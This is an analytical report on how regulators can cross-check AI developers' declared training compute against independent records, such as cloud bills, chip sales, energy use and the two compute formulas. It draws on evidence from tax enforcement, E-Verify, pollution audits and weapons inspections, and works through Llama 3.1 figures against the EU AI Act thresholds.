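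The regulator will seldom know c. It may think a record is equally likely to be fully independent or completely controlled by the developer. It should then average the chance that a false declaration matches in each case, which gives 0.525 and a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Averaging the two likelihood ratios, 19 and 0.95, would give about 10 and make the match look like far stronger evidence than it is. Here the regulator would learn more by finding out who produced the record than by measuring the agreement more exactly.

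As with m in the last section, an industry-wide estimate of c would be misleading. It would be too low, because developers that have declared a false figure have more reason than others to influence a cloud provider's log.

### Why a mismatch keeps more of its value

A true declaration fails to match with probability 1 − s. A false one fails to match only if the declarant has no control over the record and the record shows the difference, which has probability (1 − c)(1 − f). The table uses the same s and f as before, and the same 80 per cent starting chance that the declaration is true.

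| c | Ratio by which a match favours truth | Probability of truth after a match | Ratio by which a mismatch favours falsity | Share of false declarations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 99% | 19 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 96% | 17.1 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 88% | 9.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 79% | 0 | 0% |

At c = 0.5, a match has lost most of its value as evidence, but a mismatch still favours the declaration being false by 9.5 to 1. A developer that controlled the record would have made it agree, so a mismatch is a sign that the developer did not control it. However, the share of false declarations that the regulator catches has halved, and the ones it misses look like confirmed declarations.

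At c = 1, false declarations are more likely to match than true ones. If 800 of 1,000 declarations are true, all 200 false ones match, and the 40 that fail to match all come from honest developers with untidy records. A regulator that investigated only the mismatches would find no false declarations.

The number of mismatches is also a poor measure of honesty across the industry. If 200 of the 1,000 declarations were false, there would be 230 mismatches with independent records, 135 at c = 0.5 and 40 at c = 1. If all 1,000 developers were honest and the records independent, there would be about 50. So if the count falls, the regulator can't tell from that alone whether developers have become more truthful or gained more control over the records.

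### The values measured in employment checks

These probabilities are invented, but the US government has had similar ones measured. American employers use E-Verify, an online system, to compare a new worker's details with Social Security and immigration records. The research firm Westat evaluated it for the government, and FCW's *E-Verify fails to catch half of unauthorized workers, study reveals* (2010) reported that about 54 per cent of workers without permission to work passed the check, mainly through identity fraud.

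Authorised workers almost always passed. *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings*, by USCIS, the immigration agency that runs the system, reports that E-Verify at first wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of them in spring 2005 and 0.3 per cent in spring 2010, so s was above 0.99. The chance that a false claim matched was 0.54, so a match favoured the worker's claim by only about 1.8 to 1, almost the same as in the invented case with c = 0.5.

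Dark Reading's *Report Reveals Inaccuracies of DHS E-Verify System* gives the share of queries about unauthorised workers as 6.2 per cent. From that figure, we can calculate that a match lowered the chance that a worker was unauthorised from 6.2 per cent to about 3.5 per cent. Nearly everyone who passed was entitled to work, mostly because nearly everyone who applied was.

A mismatch was much stronger evidence, because on the same figures an unauthorised worker was more than 60 times as likely as an authorised one to fail to match. Still, about 6 per cent of the workers whom the system finally rejected in 2009 were authorised. Compound surnames didn't fit on forms, databases lagged by weeks, and some employers never told workers they could contest the result. Human review made rejections much more accurate. In cases that the Social Security Administration referred, 90 per cent of final rejections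 were correct when immigration staff had reviewed the mismatch first, compared with 58 per cent when they had not.

The workers who passed with borrowed identities only chose which government record the employer looked up; they didn't alter any. Since 2010, USCIS has let employers compare a worker's passport with a photograph in the system, which supplies some of the missing verification. The 54 per cent figure comes from cases in 2007 and 2008, before that change, so it is weak evidence of how well E-Verify works today.

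### When two reference records share a source

A regulator that doubts one record may look for a second. If both are fully independent, each match multiplies the odds by 19, so two matches multiply them by 361. The regulator that began 80 per cent confident would end above 99.9 per cent.

If the second record is a copy of the first, it adds no evidence. A declaration that matches the first record will also match the copy, whether or not the declaration is true, so the second likelihood ratio is 1. Copies may be hard to recognise. A developer might give a compute figure to investors, an analyst might enter it in a database, and a newspaper might quote the database. The regulator would then have documents from three organisations that all repeat the developer's figure.

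Two records can also come from separate measurements but be under the same party's control. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a dishonest developer can shape both records, and otherwise it can shape neither. A false declaration then matches both with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05², or 0.501, and a true one with probability 0.95², or 0.9025. The combined ratio is 1.80, slightly below the 1.81 for a single record, and adding a hundred more such records would not raise it.

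If the developer has a 50 per cent chance of controlling each record, and controlling one does not make it more likely to control the other, the combined ratio is 3.3. That is modest, but nearly double the ratio for one record. When choosing a second record, the regulator should therefore put more weight on finding a different keeper, whom the developer would have to influence separately, than on greater precision.

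### Estimating how many runs nobody declared

A regulator also wants to know how many runs are missing from developers' declarations. It can estimate this with capture-recapture, a method from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

Suppose developers declare 40 training runs above some size, and a reference file from cloud companies contains 50 such runs. The regulator finds 25 runs in both. Half of the runs in the reference file were declared, so the 40 declarations are probably about half of all the runs, which gives an estimated total of 40 × 50/25 = 80. The two files together contain 40 + 50 − 25 = 65 different runs, so an estimated 15 runs appear in neither.

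The regulator already knows of 25 undeclared runs because they are in the reference file. Capture-recapture also estimates how many runs are in neither file. This estimate is rough because the files are small. The usual formula gives a standard error of between six and seven runs, so the true total could plausibly be from about 67 to 92, and the number in neither file from about two to 27.

The method depends on independence even more than a single match does. It assumes that a declared run is no more likely than an undeclared one to be in the reference file. Suppose there are still 80 runs, but the developers influence the reference file so that it contains all 40 declared runs but only ten of the others. The overlap is now 40, and the estimated total is 40 × 50/40, or 50. The two files together contain 50 different runs, so the regulator would conclude that none is missing from both, when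 30 actually are, twice as many as before.

The regulator could not detect the error from the two files, because the overlap would also be large if developers had declared nearly everything. Like other mismatches, the ten undeclared runs in the file would still be good evidence, because a developer that controlled the whole file would have left them out.

The files can also depend on each other without any interference, for instance if large runs are easier to find and developers are more likely to declare them. Suppose the 80 runs consist of 40 large and 40 small ones:

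| | Declared | In reference file | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large runs | 32 | 30 | 24 | 40 |
| Small runs | 8 | 20 | 4 | 40 |
| All runs together | 40 | 50 | 28 | 71 |

The estimate is nine too low when calculated from all the runs at once. Adding separate estimates for large and small runs gives the right total. This remedy works for differences the regulator can observe, such as size or location, but not for a developer's wish to conceal a run.

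Missed links raise the estimate instead. If the regulator misses five of the 25 true links, perhaps because subsidiaries' names are on the bills, the overlap drops to 20 and the estimate rises to 100. The number of runs apparently in neither file would rise from 15 to 30, even though no more runs had taken place. A third file would help the regulator test whether the first two overlap more than they should, but if the developers had influenced that file as well, it would repeat the error.

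### Four forms of source control

Source control is the declarant's power over the reference record. A developer may write the record, select what the checker sees, define what the record measures, or have leverage over whoever keeps it. These four forms of control affect the calculation differently.

The credit file is a case of writing, and so is an energy figure that a developer has calculated from its own compute figure. In both cases, c is close to 1. A developer may control only part of a record, though. For example, a cloud company may meter chip-hours itself but take the job description from its customer. The bill would then be independent evidence of how much computing took place, but no evidence of whether it was training or something else. The regulator therefore has to trace each field to the person or meter that produced it.

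A developer can also select from honest records, as E-Verify's unauthorised workers did when they presented somebody else's identity. Selection raises f. Suppose a developer has ten independent records, each with a 5 per cent chance of agreeing with a false figure, and shows the regulator one that agrees. The chance that at least one of the ten agrees is 40 per cent if the figure is false and almost 100 per cent if it is true, so the likelihood ratio is 2.5 instead of 19. The regulator can recover the lost evidential value by asking for all ten records or by choosing one itself, but either way it has to know that the ten exist.

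Definitions can make a match worthless even when nobody has altered or hidden any records. One example was the cloud log that covered a final run but not the teacher model. A match with that log is equally likely whether the claim about the project's total is true or false, so f equals s and the likelihood ratio is 1. For a useful comparison, the regulator has to define what counts before anybody extracts the records.

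Leverage is the hardest form of influence to detect from the record itself. A cloud provider or outside evaluator may take its own measurements and still depend on the developer for revenue, future contracts or access to the next model. In the credit card case, some genuine businesses processed false charges in return for a share of the profits. The NIST guidelines treat collusion as possible wherever a checker's staff can influence a decision, and require controls against it. Evidence on how often auditors give in to the clients who pay them comes from other fields, such as tax and pollution control. A developer that owns its data centres keeps the records itself, so it needs no leverage.

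The power to refuse access is less harmful if the checker can see the refusal. A credit applicant can refuse to let a bank check their details with the Social Security Administration, but the bank knows when they have refused, and they can't alter the agency's answer. An AI developer, by contrast, might end an evaluator's access without the regulator knowing. The regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to authorise access in advance and record keepers to report any withdrawal directly to the regulator.

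## How well cross-checks have worked in tax, pollution audits and weapons inspection

Most of the probabilities in the last section were invented. Tax offices, a pollution regulator in India and weapons inspectors have checked real declarations against other records, and their results show which of those records stayed reliable when someone had a reason to make them match.

### Income that an employer also reports

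In Denmark, employers and banks report much of people's income directly to the tax office. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, half of them randomly selected for thorough audits. The auditors found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. The following year, the tax office sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The letters changed how much self-reported income people declared, but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was hardly anything to correct.

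The gap is similar in the United States. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, taxpayers report wages with 99 per cent accuracy, but misreport about 55 per cent of income on which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives little or no information, such as some farm and rental income. These figures are projections for 2022, and the IRS notes that they rest largely on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. They were still the latest estimates in mid-2026 because the IRS had delayed its next update.

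Cross-checking probably doesn't explain the whole gap in tax compliance between employees and groups such as farmers and landlords, who also differ from employees in other ways. American employers also withhold tax from wages before paying them, and the IRS finds that this raises compliance further. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) cites a cleaner comparison from Chile, where the economist Dina Pomeranz studied randomly assigned audit threats. The threats had much less effect on sales that both buyer and seller report than on other sales, which suggests that double reporting was already deterring evasion.

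An employer has reason to record wages correctly because it deducts them from its taxable profit, so understating them would raise its tax bill unless it also hid revenue. A cloud company similarly has reason to count chip-hours correctly, because it bills for them. But a large employer gains little from falsifying one worker's record, whereas a cloud company with only a few large AI customers has much to lose by contradicting any of them.

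### Ecuador's firms and their "other administrative costs"

Ecuador's tax authority began cross-checking company tax returns on a large scale in 2011. It estimated each firm's revenue by adding up the purchases its business customers reported, and supplemented this with card, customs and bank records. The firm could do little about its customers' reports, because customers have to list their purchases to deduct them. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found in *Dodging the Taxman* (2017) that 24 per cent of returns declared less revenue than these sources showed.

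The authority emailed almost 8,000 notices asking firms to amend their returns. The notices for 2008 said only that the declared revenue was too low, while those for 2009 and 2010 also gave the authority's own figure. The last two columns of the table cover only the firms that then raised their declared revenue.

| Tax year | Notice gave the figure | Notified firms that amended | Amending firms that matched the figure exactly | Revenue added per dollar of discrepancy | Costs added per dollar of added revenue |
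|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | No | 19% | 6% | $0.36 | $0.94 |
| 2009 | Yes | 11% | 39% | $0.92 | $1.03 |
| 2010 | Yes | 16% | 35% | $0.93 | $0.99 |

Most firms did nothing. Some of the emails never arrived, but firms also had little to fear. The authority could prosecute them only if it had delivered the notice by hand, which was too expensive, so it could not easily act on the thousands of mismatches it had found.

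The firms that did raise their declared revenue also declared higher costs, on average 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, so their taxable profit rose by only about 3.7 cents per dollar of discrepancy. They most often added to "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to verify. Some firms may have honestly forgotten both sales and costs the first time, but this is unlikely to explain the pattern, since more than half of the discrepancies exceeded $50,000 and 28 per cent of notified firms had originally declared no revenue.

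The authority also had incomplete third-party reports of costs. It could use them to establish a firm's minimum costs, but not to show that the firm had claimed too much. Separating genuine costs from false ones took a full audit, which is the expense that cross-checking is supposed to avoid.

A compute figure has several lines too. It is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieved. Suppose the developer that declared 10,000 chips also declared a utilisation of 40 per cent. If it accepted the bill for 14,000 chips but revised its utilisation to 29 per cent, the total would still be about 9×10²⁴ FLOP. A regulator should therefore have all the lines on file before it questions one of them. If correcting one line leaves the total unchanged, the regulator has reason to examine the others.

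The two kinds of notice also show that a regulator loses evidence by disclosing its figure. Firms that knew the figure often copied it exactly, so their agreement afterwards was almost worthless as evidence. Firms that didn't know it added only 36 cents per dollar of discrepancy, which showed that many were still underreporting after their correction. The comparison is not exact, because the authority didn't assign the notices at random and selected firms somewhat differently for 2008. The loss of evidence is another reason to hear a developer's explanation before disclosing the contradicting figure, unless the regulator only wants that one line corrected.

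### How many people have to keep a secret

A cross-check fails if the third party agrees to report the same false figures. An employer and its staff could agree to report lower wages and share the tax they save, and their reports would match. Kleven and colleagues model when such an agreement can last. A large firm needs accurate books to run its business, so if it gives the tax office false ones, anyone who knows about both sets can expose the difference.

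Suppose N employees know of a tax evasion scheme, and each has a probability ε of revealing it, whether through a quarrel, a troubled conscience or a mistake. The probability that nobody does is (1 − ε)ᴺ, so the probability of exposure is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. Evading a dollar of tax saves a dollar at first, but if the scheme is exposed, the participants repay that dollar plus a fine of θ dollars. Evasion therefore stops paying once the expected cost per dollar evaded, (1 + θ) × (1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ), reaches 1 dollar.

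If the fine is half the evaded tax (θ = 0.5), the probability of exposure has to reach two-thirds. That takes 110 people if each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the secret, and with 20 people the probability is only 18 per cent. If each person's chance is 0.1 per cent, it takes 1,099 people.

Whistleblower rewards sharply reduce the number of people who can keep tax evasion secret. Suppose a whistleblower receives a share δ of the money the authorities recover. In the model, an employee stays silent only if their own share of the evaded income is at least δ. These shares can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so an agreement to stay silent can't hold among more than 1/δ people. The United States pays whistleblowers 15 to 30 per cent of the tax recovered in cases above $2 million, so in the model at most six people could keep the secret at the lower rate, and three at the higher. In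 practice, fear of retaliation could keep a larger group quiet.

Nobody has tested the model directly. Kleven and colleagues show that tax compliance rises with firm size, across countries and among firms in the same country. This fits the model, although large firms also differ from small ones in other ways. The model also suggests that large firms would still evade tax through illegal shelters, because a shelter can save a company a great deal of money while only a few accountants understand it. Kleven and colleagues think most corporate income tax evasion happens this way.

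A large AI developer has many employees, but only those who know both the true compute figure and the declared one can notice a discrepancy. The engineers who ran the training may never see the figure in the documentation kept for regulators. If the developer had to publish that figure, or show it to those engineers, many more people could do so, at very little cost. A false cloud record would also require help from people at the cloud company, which makes the secret harder to keep even if there are only a few such companies.

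Two of the model's assumptions fit AI developers less well. The first is that each person decides independently, but employees who own shares in a developer would all lose money if it were exposed. The second is that rewards come out of recovered tax. A false compute figure leaves no unpaid tax to recover, so any reward would have to come from the fine. Fifteen per cent of the largest fine for a first violation in California, New York or Illinois is $150,000, which may be less than an employee would lose on their shares. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, fifteen per cent of the maximum EU fine is €225 million.

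### Auditors whom the factory doesn't choose

Since 1996, many of the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules limited how long an audit firm could work for one factory, and dishonest auditors could lose their certification, but regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the results were unreliable.

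*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement at 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, moved to the new system, and the rest stayed in the old one. In the new system, the research team assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay instead ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones.

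Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than a proper one would cost at most of them. This suggests auditors often didn't take all the measurements. They reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit for airborne particles, while the repeated readings put the figure at 59 per cent. A narrow band just below the limit contained 73 per cent of the auditors' readings, compared with 19 per cent of the repeated ones.

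Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, these results imply that they passed about 65 per cent of violations under the old system and 14 per cent under the new one. The likelihood ratio described in the last section, which here measures how strongly a report of compliance favours actual compliance, therefore rose from only 1.5 to about 7.

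Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at factories that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. Factories in the new system, especially the dirtiest, also reduced their emissions. They had reason to take an honest report seriously because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten during the year before the experiment, while Ecuador's firms faced no comparable threat.

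Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A well-paid auditor could still accept money from the factory if nobody repeated the readings, and a reputation for leniency would bring in work if factories still chose their auditors. Some false reporting remained. Under the new system, 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeated readings.

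AI developers often choose their own outside evaluators, so the case for assigning evaluators is similar to that in Gujarat, but there are far fewer developers and evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. If only two organisations could evaluate the most advanced models, random assignment would keep sending the same two to each developer, and both would have reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

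Spot checks also deter more when auditors file many reports. An auditor with 15 reports, each with a one-in-five chance of being rechecked, has a 3.5 per cent chance of escaping every check. For an evaluator with three reports a year, the chance is 51 per cent. A regulator with so few reports would do better to repeat some of the tests in every one. Central payment is easier to apply to AI evaluation because it works with any number of evaluators, but it would achieve less if developers could still decide which evaluators got access to their models.

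### Iraq's imports of growth media

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission had to verify Iraq's declarations about its weapons programmes. Iraq maintained that it had never had biological weapons, only a basic research programme with ten staff. In autumn 1994, according to a history by the American research group FAS, the commission tried to account for all the equipment and growth media that Iraq had acquired. Growth media are nutrients for growing bacteria, and hospitals use them to diagnose infections. That December, the commission asked several governments what they knew of sales to Iraq. Israel supplied records of ten tons of growth media from the British company Oxoid, according to intelligence experts cited by the news agency JTA.

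Iraq said it had imported the growth media for its hospitals. In April 1995, a report by the United Nations (1995) compared the imports with what hospitals needed. By Iraq's own account, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, but it had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms in 1988 alone. That was almost 200 years' supply of a product guaranteed for four or five years. It came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although hospitals normally receive packages of a kilogram or less because the contents spoil quickly after opening. The imports also left out the types hospitals used most.

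The inspectors found about 22 tons still in storage, which left 17 tons to explain. Iraq said it had sent the missing material to hospitals in regions where rioters later destroyed it, along with all the paperwork. At the declared rate, hospitals would have needed at most 1.4 tons from 1988 to 1994, even if they had used nothing else.

Iraq at first produced documents as evidence that a Health Ministry store had received the media, but later admitted that it had "recreated" them. The documents agreed with Iraq's account because Iraq had written them to support it. The foreign sales records were much harder for Iraq to influence, because sellers outside its control had made them years before the inspectors asked.

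Even so, a seller knows only some of the facts first-hand. Iraq had falsified the certificate for a fermenter, a vessel for growing micro-organisms, by naming a different site as its destination. The supplier's record was therefore good evidence of what Iraq had bought, but not of where Iraq would use the fermenter.

By October, Iraq had acknowledged an offensive biological weapons programme (United Nations, 1995). The imports had shown that Iraq's account was false, but they could not show everything it had made. The commission obtained a large cache of documents only after a senior general, Hussein Kamal, left the country in August 1995. The United Nations (1999) reported that the commission still had no firm basis for either side of a balance of biological materials, and that several governments had yet to answer questions about Iraq's purchases.

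AI chips also come from a few suppliers that record sales for their own purposes, so a regulator would have only a few companies to ask. But chips can run for years, whereas growth media get used up, so a chip purchase, like a year's cloud bills, sets only an upper limit on the size of a training run. Developers have ordinary reasons to own many more chips than one training run needs, so a purchase would rarely look as implausible as 39 tons of growth media did as a hospital supply.

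### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's first declaration to the IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, did not match samples that the country had let inspectors take. In 1992 it showed them less than 100 grams of plutonium. According to an account published by the United Nations, North Korea said this was all it had ever separated, in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from one reactor.

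Separating plutonium from used fuel leaves radioactive waste. If the plutonium and waste came from the same operation, their isotope mixes should be consistent with each other and with the time the fuel spent in the reactor. The IAEA found that North Korea's plutonium, its waste and the declared history of its fuel were inconsistent with one another. In a separate statement, the IAEA explained that the waste indicated plutonium North Korea had not declared, while the declared plutonium indicated waste that inspectors had not been able to sample. Discussions that began in summer 1992 resolved some minor inconsistencies but not the major ones.

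North Korea had considerable control over which materials inspectors saw, but it could not change the isotopes in a sample, and a false account had to fit several samples at once. An AI regulator could ask for several records of one training run, such as job logs, power readings and saved intermediate versions of the model, and check whether they agree in detail. These records would be easier to alter than isotopes, and power readings alone wouldn't distinguish training from serving customers.

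Analysis of the samples also could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, which was the most important question. According to an account published by the United Nations, 40 to 50 kilograms would be enough for five to ten warheads, so a few grams would have been far less serious than several kilograms. The IAEA could still conclude that the declaration was incomplete, but a regulator enforcing a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would also need to know how much computing was missing from a developer's declaration.

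## Checking a declared compute figure against the developer's other figures

The inspectors in North Korea found contradictions among materials that the country itself had let them sample. A regulator with only an AI developer's own paperwork can also look for contradictions, because there is more than one way to calculate training compute, each using different figures.

### Two formulas

One formula counts what the chips did. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, gives it as

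C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, and H is each chip's theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second. U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the run achieved.

The other formula starts from the model and its training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, P counts only the active ones. Erben and colleagues explain that the six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to run a token through the model (the forward pass) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards (the backward pass).

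### Both formulas applied to Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published enough about it for outsiders to try both formulas. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The second formula therefore gives 6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 1.56×10¹³, or 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which is also the total Meta reports.

This simple formula leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the step that relates each token to the others in the same text. That compute grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result with a detailed count of 4.06×10²⁵ FLOP, so the simple figure is about 6 per cent too low. NVIDIA, which makes the chips Meta used, says that training this model on one sequence takes 2.17×10¹⁶ FLOP. If every sequence had 8,192 tokens, the whole run would take 4.1×10²⁵ FLOP.

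The chip-hours for the hardware formula come from Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers all three sizes of the model. Training the 405B version took 30.84 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format Meta used. At peak speed, the chips would have done 1.10×10²⁶ FLOP. Meta's paper gives a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, depending on the stage of training, so the total is between 4.2×10²⁵ and 4.7×10²⁵ FLOP. At 41 per cent, the figure for 16,384 chips and texts of ordinary length, the total is 4.5×10²⁵ FLOP, almost a fifth more than the simple formula gives.

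Lost time probably explains some of the gap. The run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, and Meta counts a little over 90 per cent of the elapsed time as useful training. If a tenth of the chip-hours on the model card were lost this way, the hardware total would fall to 4.05×10²⁵, almost exactly the detailed count.

### Where the utilisation figure comes from

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the utilisation isn't a separate measurement. The usual calculation, shown in NVIDIA's instructions, divides the operations that the model's design requires for one training step by the time the step took, the number of chips and their peak speed. The hardware formula multiplies by chips, speed and time, so these cancel out and leave the operations that the design requires.

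A mistake in the operations per token would therefore affect both totals equally, but the comparison still tests whether the declared number of tokens fits the declared training speed and time.

A regulator can learn more by dividing the declared compute by what the chips could have done at full speed, and asking whether the resulting utilisation is believable. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. The result for Llama 3.1 405B is 35 per cent, well within that range. The table applies the same calculation to Meta's smaller models, using the chip-hours on the company's model card and about 15 trillion tokens for each.

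| Model | From parameters and tokens | From chip-hours at 41% utilisation | Ratio | Utilisation at which the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2×10²³ | 2.1×10²⁴ | 3.0 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3×10²⁴ | 1.02×10²⁵ | 1.6 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10²⁵ | 4.5×10²⁵ | 1.2 | 35% |

The figures for the smallest model differ threefold, and the utilisation needed to reconcile them is below the usual range. One possible innocent explanation is that the smaller models used their chips less efficiently than the largest, the only one for which Meta reported 41 per cent utilisation. Another is that the chip-hours may include later stages of training, while the token counts cover only pre-training.

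One calculation puts the 70B model just above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other puts it well below. The difference had no legal effect at the time, because Meta released the model a year before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. A regulator that found the same discrepancy today would have to decide which figure to accept.

### Estimates from energy use and from performance

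Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator also make its own estimates. One starts from the energy used in training. Dividing this by the power each chip draws gives the chip-hours, which then go into the hardware formula.

This only works if someone measured the energy. Meta's card lists 700 watts per chip, which is the H100's rated maximum, and its emissions figures come to about 290 tonnes of carbon dioxide per million chip-hours for each of the three models. Meta evidently calculated the emissions from the chip-hours, so a regulator working backwards would only recover the chip-hours. In its paper on the earlier Llama 2, quoted in the online discussion *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, Meta acknowledged that a chip's power use depends on its utilisation and that its estimate left out cooling and networking. Published energy figures may also leave out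 some of the work. *A Full Accounting of Models’ GPU Use* notes that environmental assessments typically focus on the final training run. Meter readings from an electricity company would be much better evidence.

The other estimate starts from how well the model performs. Researchers have found that a language model's errors in predicting unseen text fall smoothly as its parameters, data and training compute increase, a relationship they call a scaling law. Those errors help predict the model's scores on standard tests. A regulator could work backwards from the scores to estimate the compute, and would need access to the model but no technical details from the developer.

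Developers themselves predict a model's test scores from its training compute. Meta trained a series of small models on no more than 10²² FLOP each and combined their results with data from older models to forecast the 405B model's score on one science test. The forecast was only slightly too low. But a regulator usually doesn't have small models trained on the same data as the large one, so its estimate would be much rougher.

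Meta's results also show that benchmark scores are a poor guide to small differences in compute. The 405B model, trained with about six times the compute of the 70B model, scored only seven points higher on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions (71.6 against 64.6). If scores rise by the same amount each time compute doubles, a run of 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP would score only about two points more than a run of 0.9×10²⁵. Other factors can easily change a score by that much. Erben and colleagues describe a late stage in the training of Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, that raised its average score by three points using about 5×10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the original training compute.

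An estimate of compute based on a model's performance could expose a declared figure that is far too low, but not one that is 40 per cent too low. It could also cast suspicion on a developer whose model performed well because of better data or methods.

### A tenfold test for a twofold error

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report the results of both formulas. They would treat it as evidence of non-compliance if the results differed by an implausible amount, which they put at more than tenfold, or didn't fit the developer's other disclosures. They note that honest estimates by the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two, which makes it harder to attribute a disagreement to fraud. The average difference was about 1.4-fold among 23 models for which they could compare the two.

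Suppose a run took 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP and the developer declares 0.9×10²⁵. Even if the regulator's second estimate is exactly right, the two figures differ by a factor of only 1.67. Honest estimates can differ by that much, and the gap for Llama 3.1 70B is almost as large. The declaration would fail the tenfold test only if the second estimate were above 9×10²⁵ FLOP.

A stricter test wouldn't help much. Suppose the regulator questions every declaration that differs more than twofold from its own estimate, and 95 per cent of honest declarations pass. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a declaration of 0.9×10²⁵ for this run would still pass about 70 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio for a match is 0.95/0.70, or 1.4, so a regulator that was 80 per cent confident in the declaration would be about 85 per cent confident after a match. This assumes that the second estimate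 is fully independent of the developer, which it usually isn't.

The European Commission expects much more accuracy from developers than this test could confirm. The annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lets developers use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer whose run took 1.5×10²⁵ FLOP could therefore report no less than about 1.15×10²⁵, so 0.9×10²⁵ would be well outside the margin. If the true figure is between 30 and 100 per cent above the declared one, the declaration breaks the guidelines, but comparing the two formulas may not reveal the breach.

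Even the 30 per cent margin is wide for a developer close to the threshold. A reported figure of 9×10²⁴ is acceptable if the true total is anything up to 1.17×10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The Commission allows the margin partly because developers may have to estimate before training is complete. That reason no longer applies once the run has finished and the developer has logs, so a regulator could then reasonably ask for a more exact figure.

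Erben and colleagues argue that errors of this size, such as mistaking a run of 2×10²⁵ FLOP for one of 4×10²⁵, matter little because compute thresholds work on the scale of orders of magnitude. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the most advanced models, since a model doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP. But the legal duties begin at exactly that figure, so even a small understatement near it matters.

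Erben and colleagues would combine the two estimates into a single number by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For Llama 3.1 70B, the geometric mean is 8.0×10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The regulator should look at the two estimates separately before averaging them, because the average doesn't show how far apart they were.

The Commission didn't adopt dual reporting. Developers may choose either formula or another method, but they must document their assumptions and uncertainties. The regulator can therefore make the comparison only if it asks for the missing figures.

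### Why honest figures differ

Some of the disagreement comes from which operations are counted. To save memory, training software can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the number of operations per parameter and token from six to eight, so a run that the formula puts at 10²⁵ FLOP would execute about 1.33×10²⁵. The Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out. In this case, a regulator that estimated the total from all the operations the chips performed would get a figure a third higher than the developer declared, although both had calculated correctly.

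A hardware-based compute estimate can double depending on the number format used. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts operations equally in every format, so a regulator has to know which one the run used. If a run used several formats and the logs don't separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest, which may overstate the total. For experimental networks with one-bit parameters, they depart from equal counting and suggest that the six in the formula could fall to 0.16. That figure reflects the energy saved by simpler operations rather than the number of operations performed.

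In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's specialised parts. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token but the regulator enters the total in the formula, the result is ten times too high. An honest developer would then come close to failing the tenfold test. The hardware formula avoids this problem because idle parameters use no chip time.

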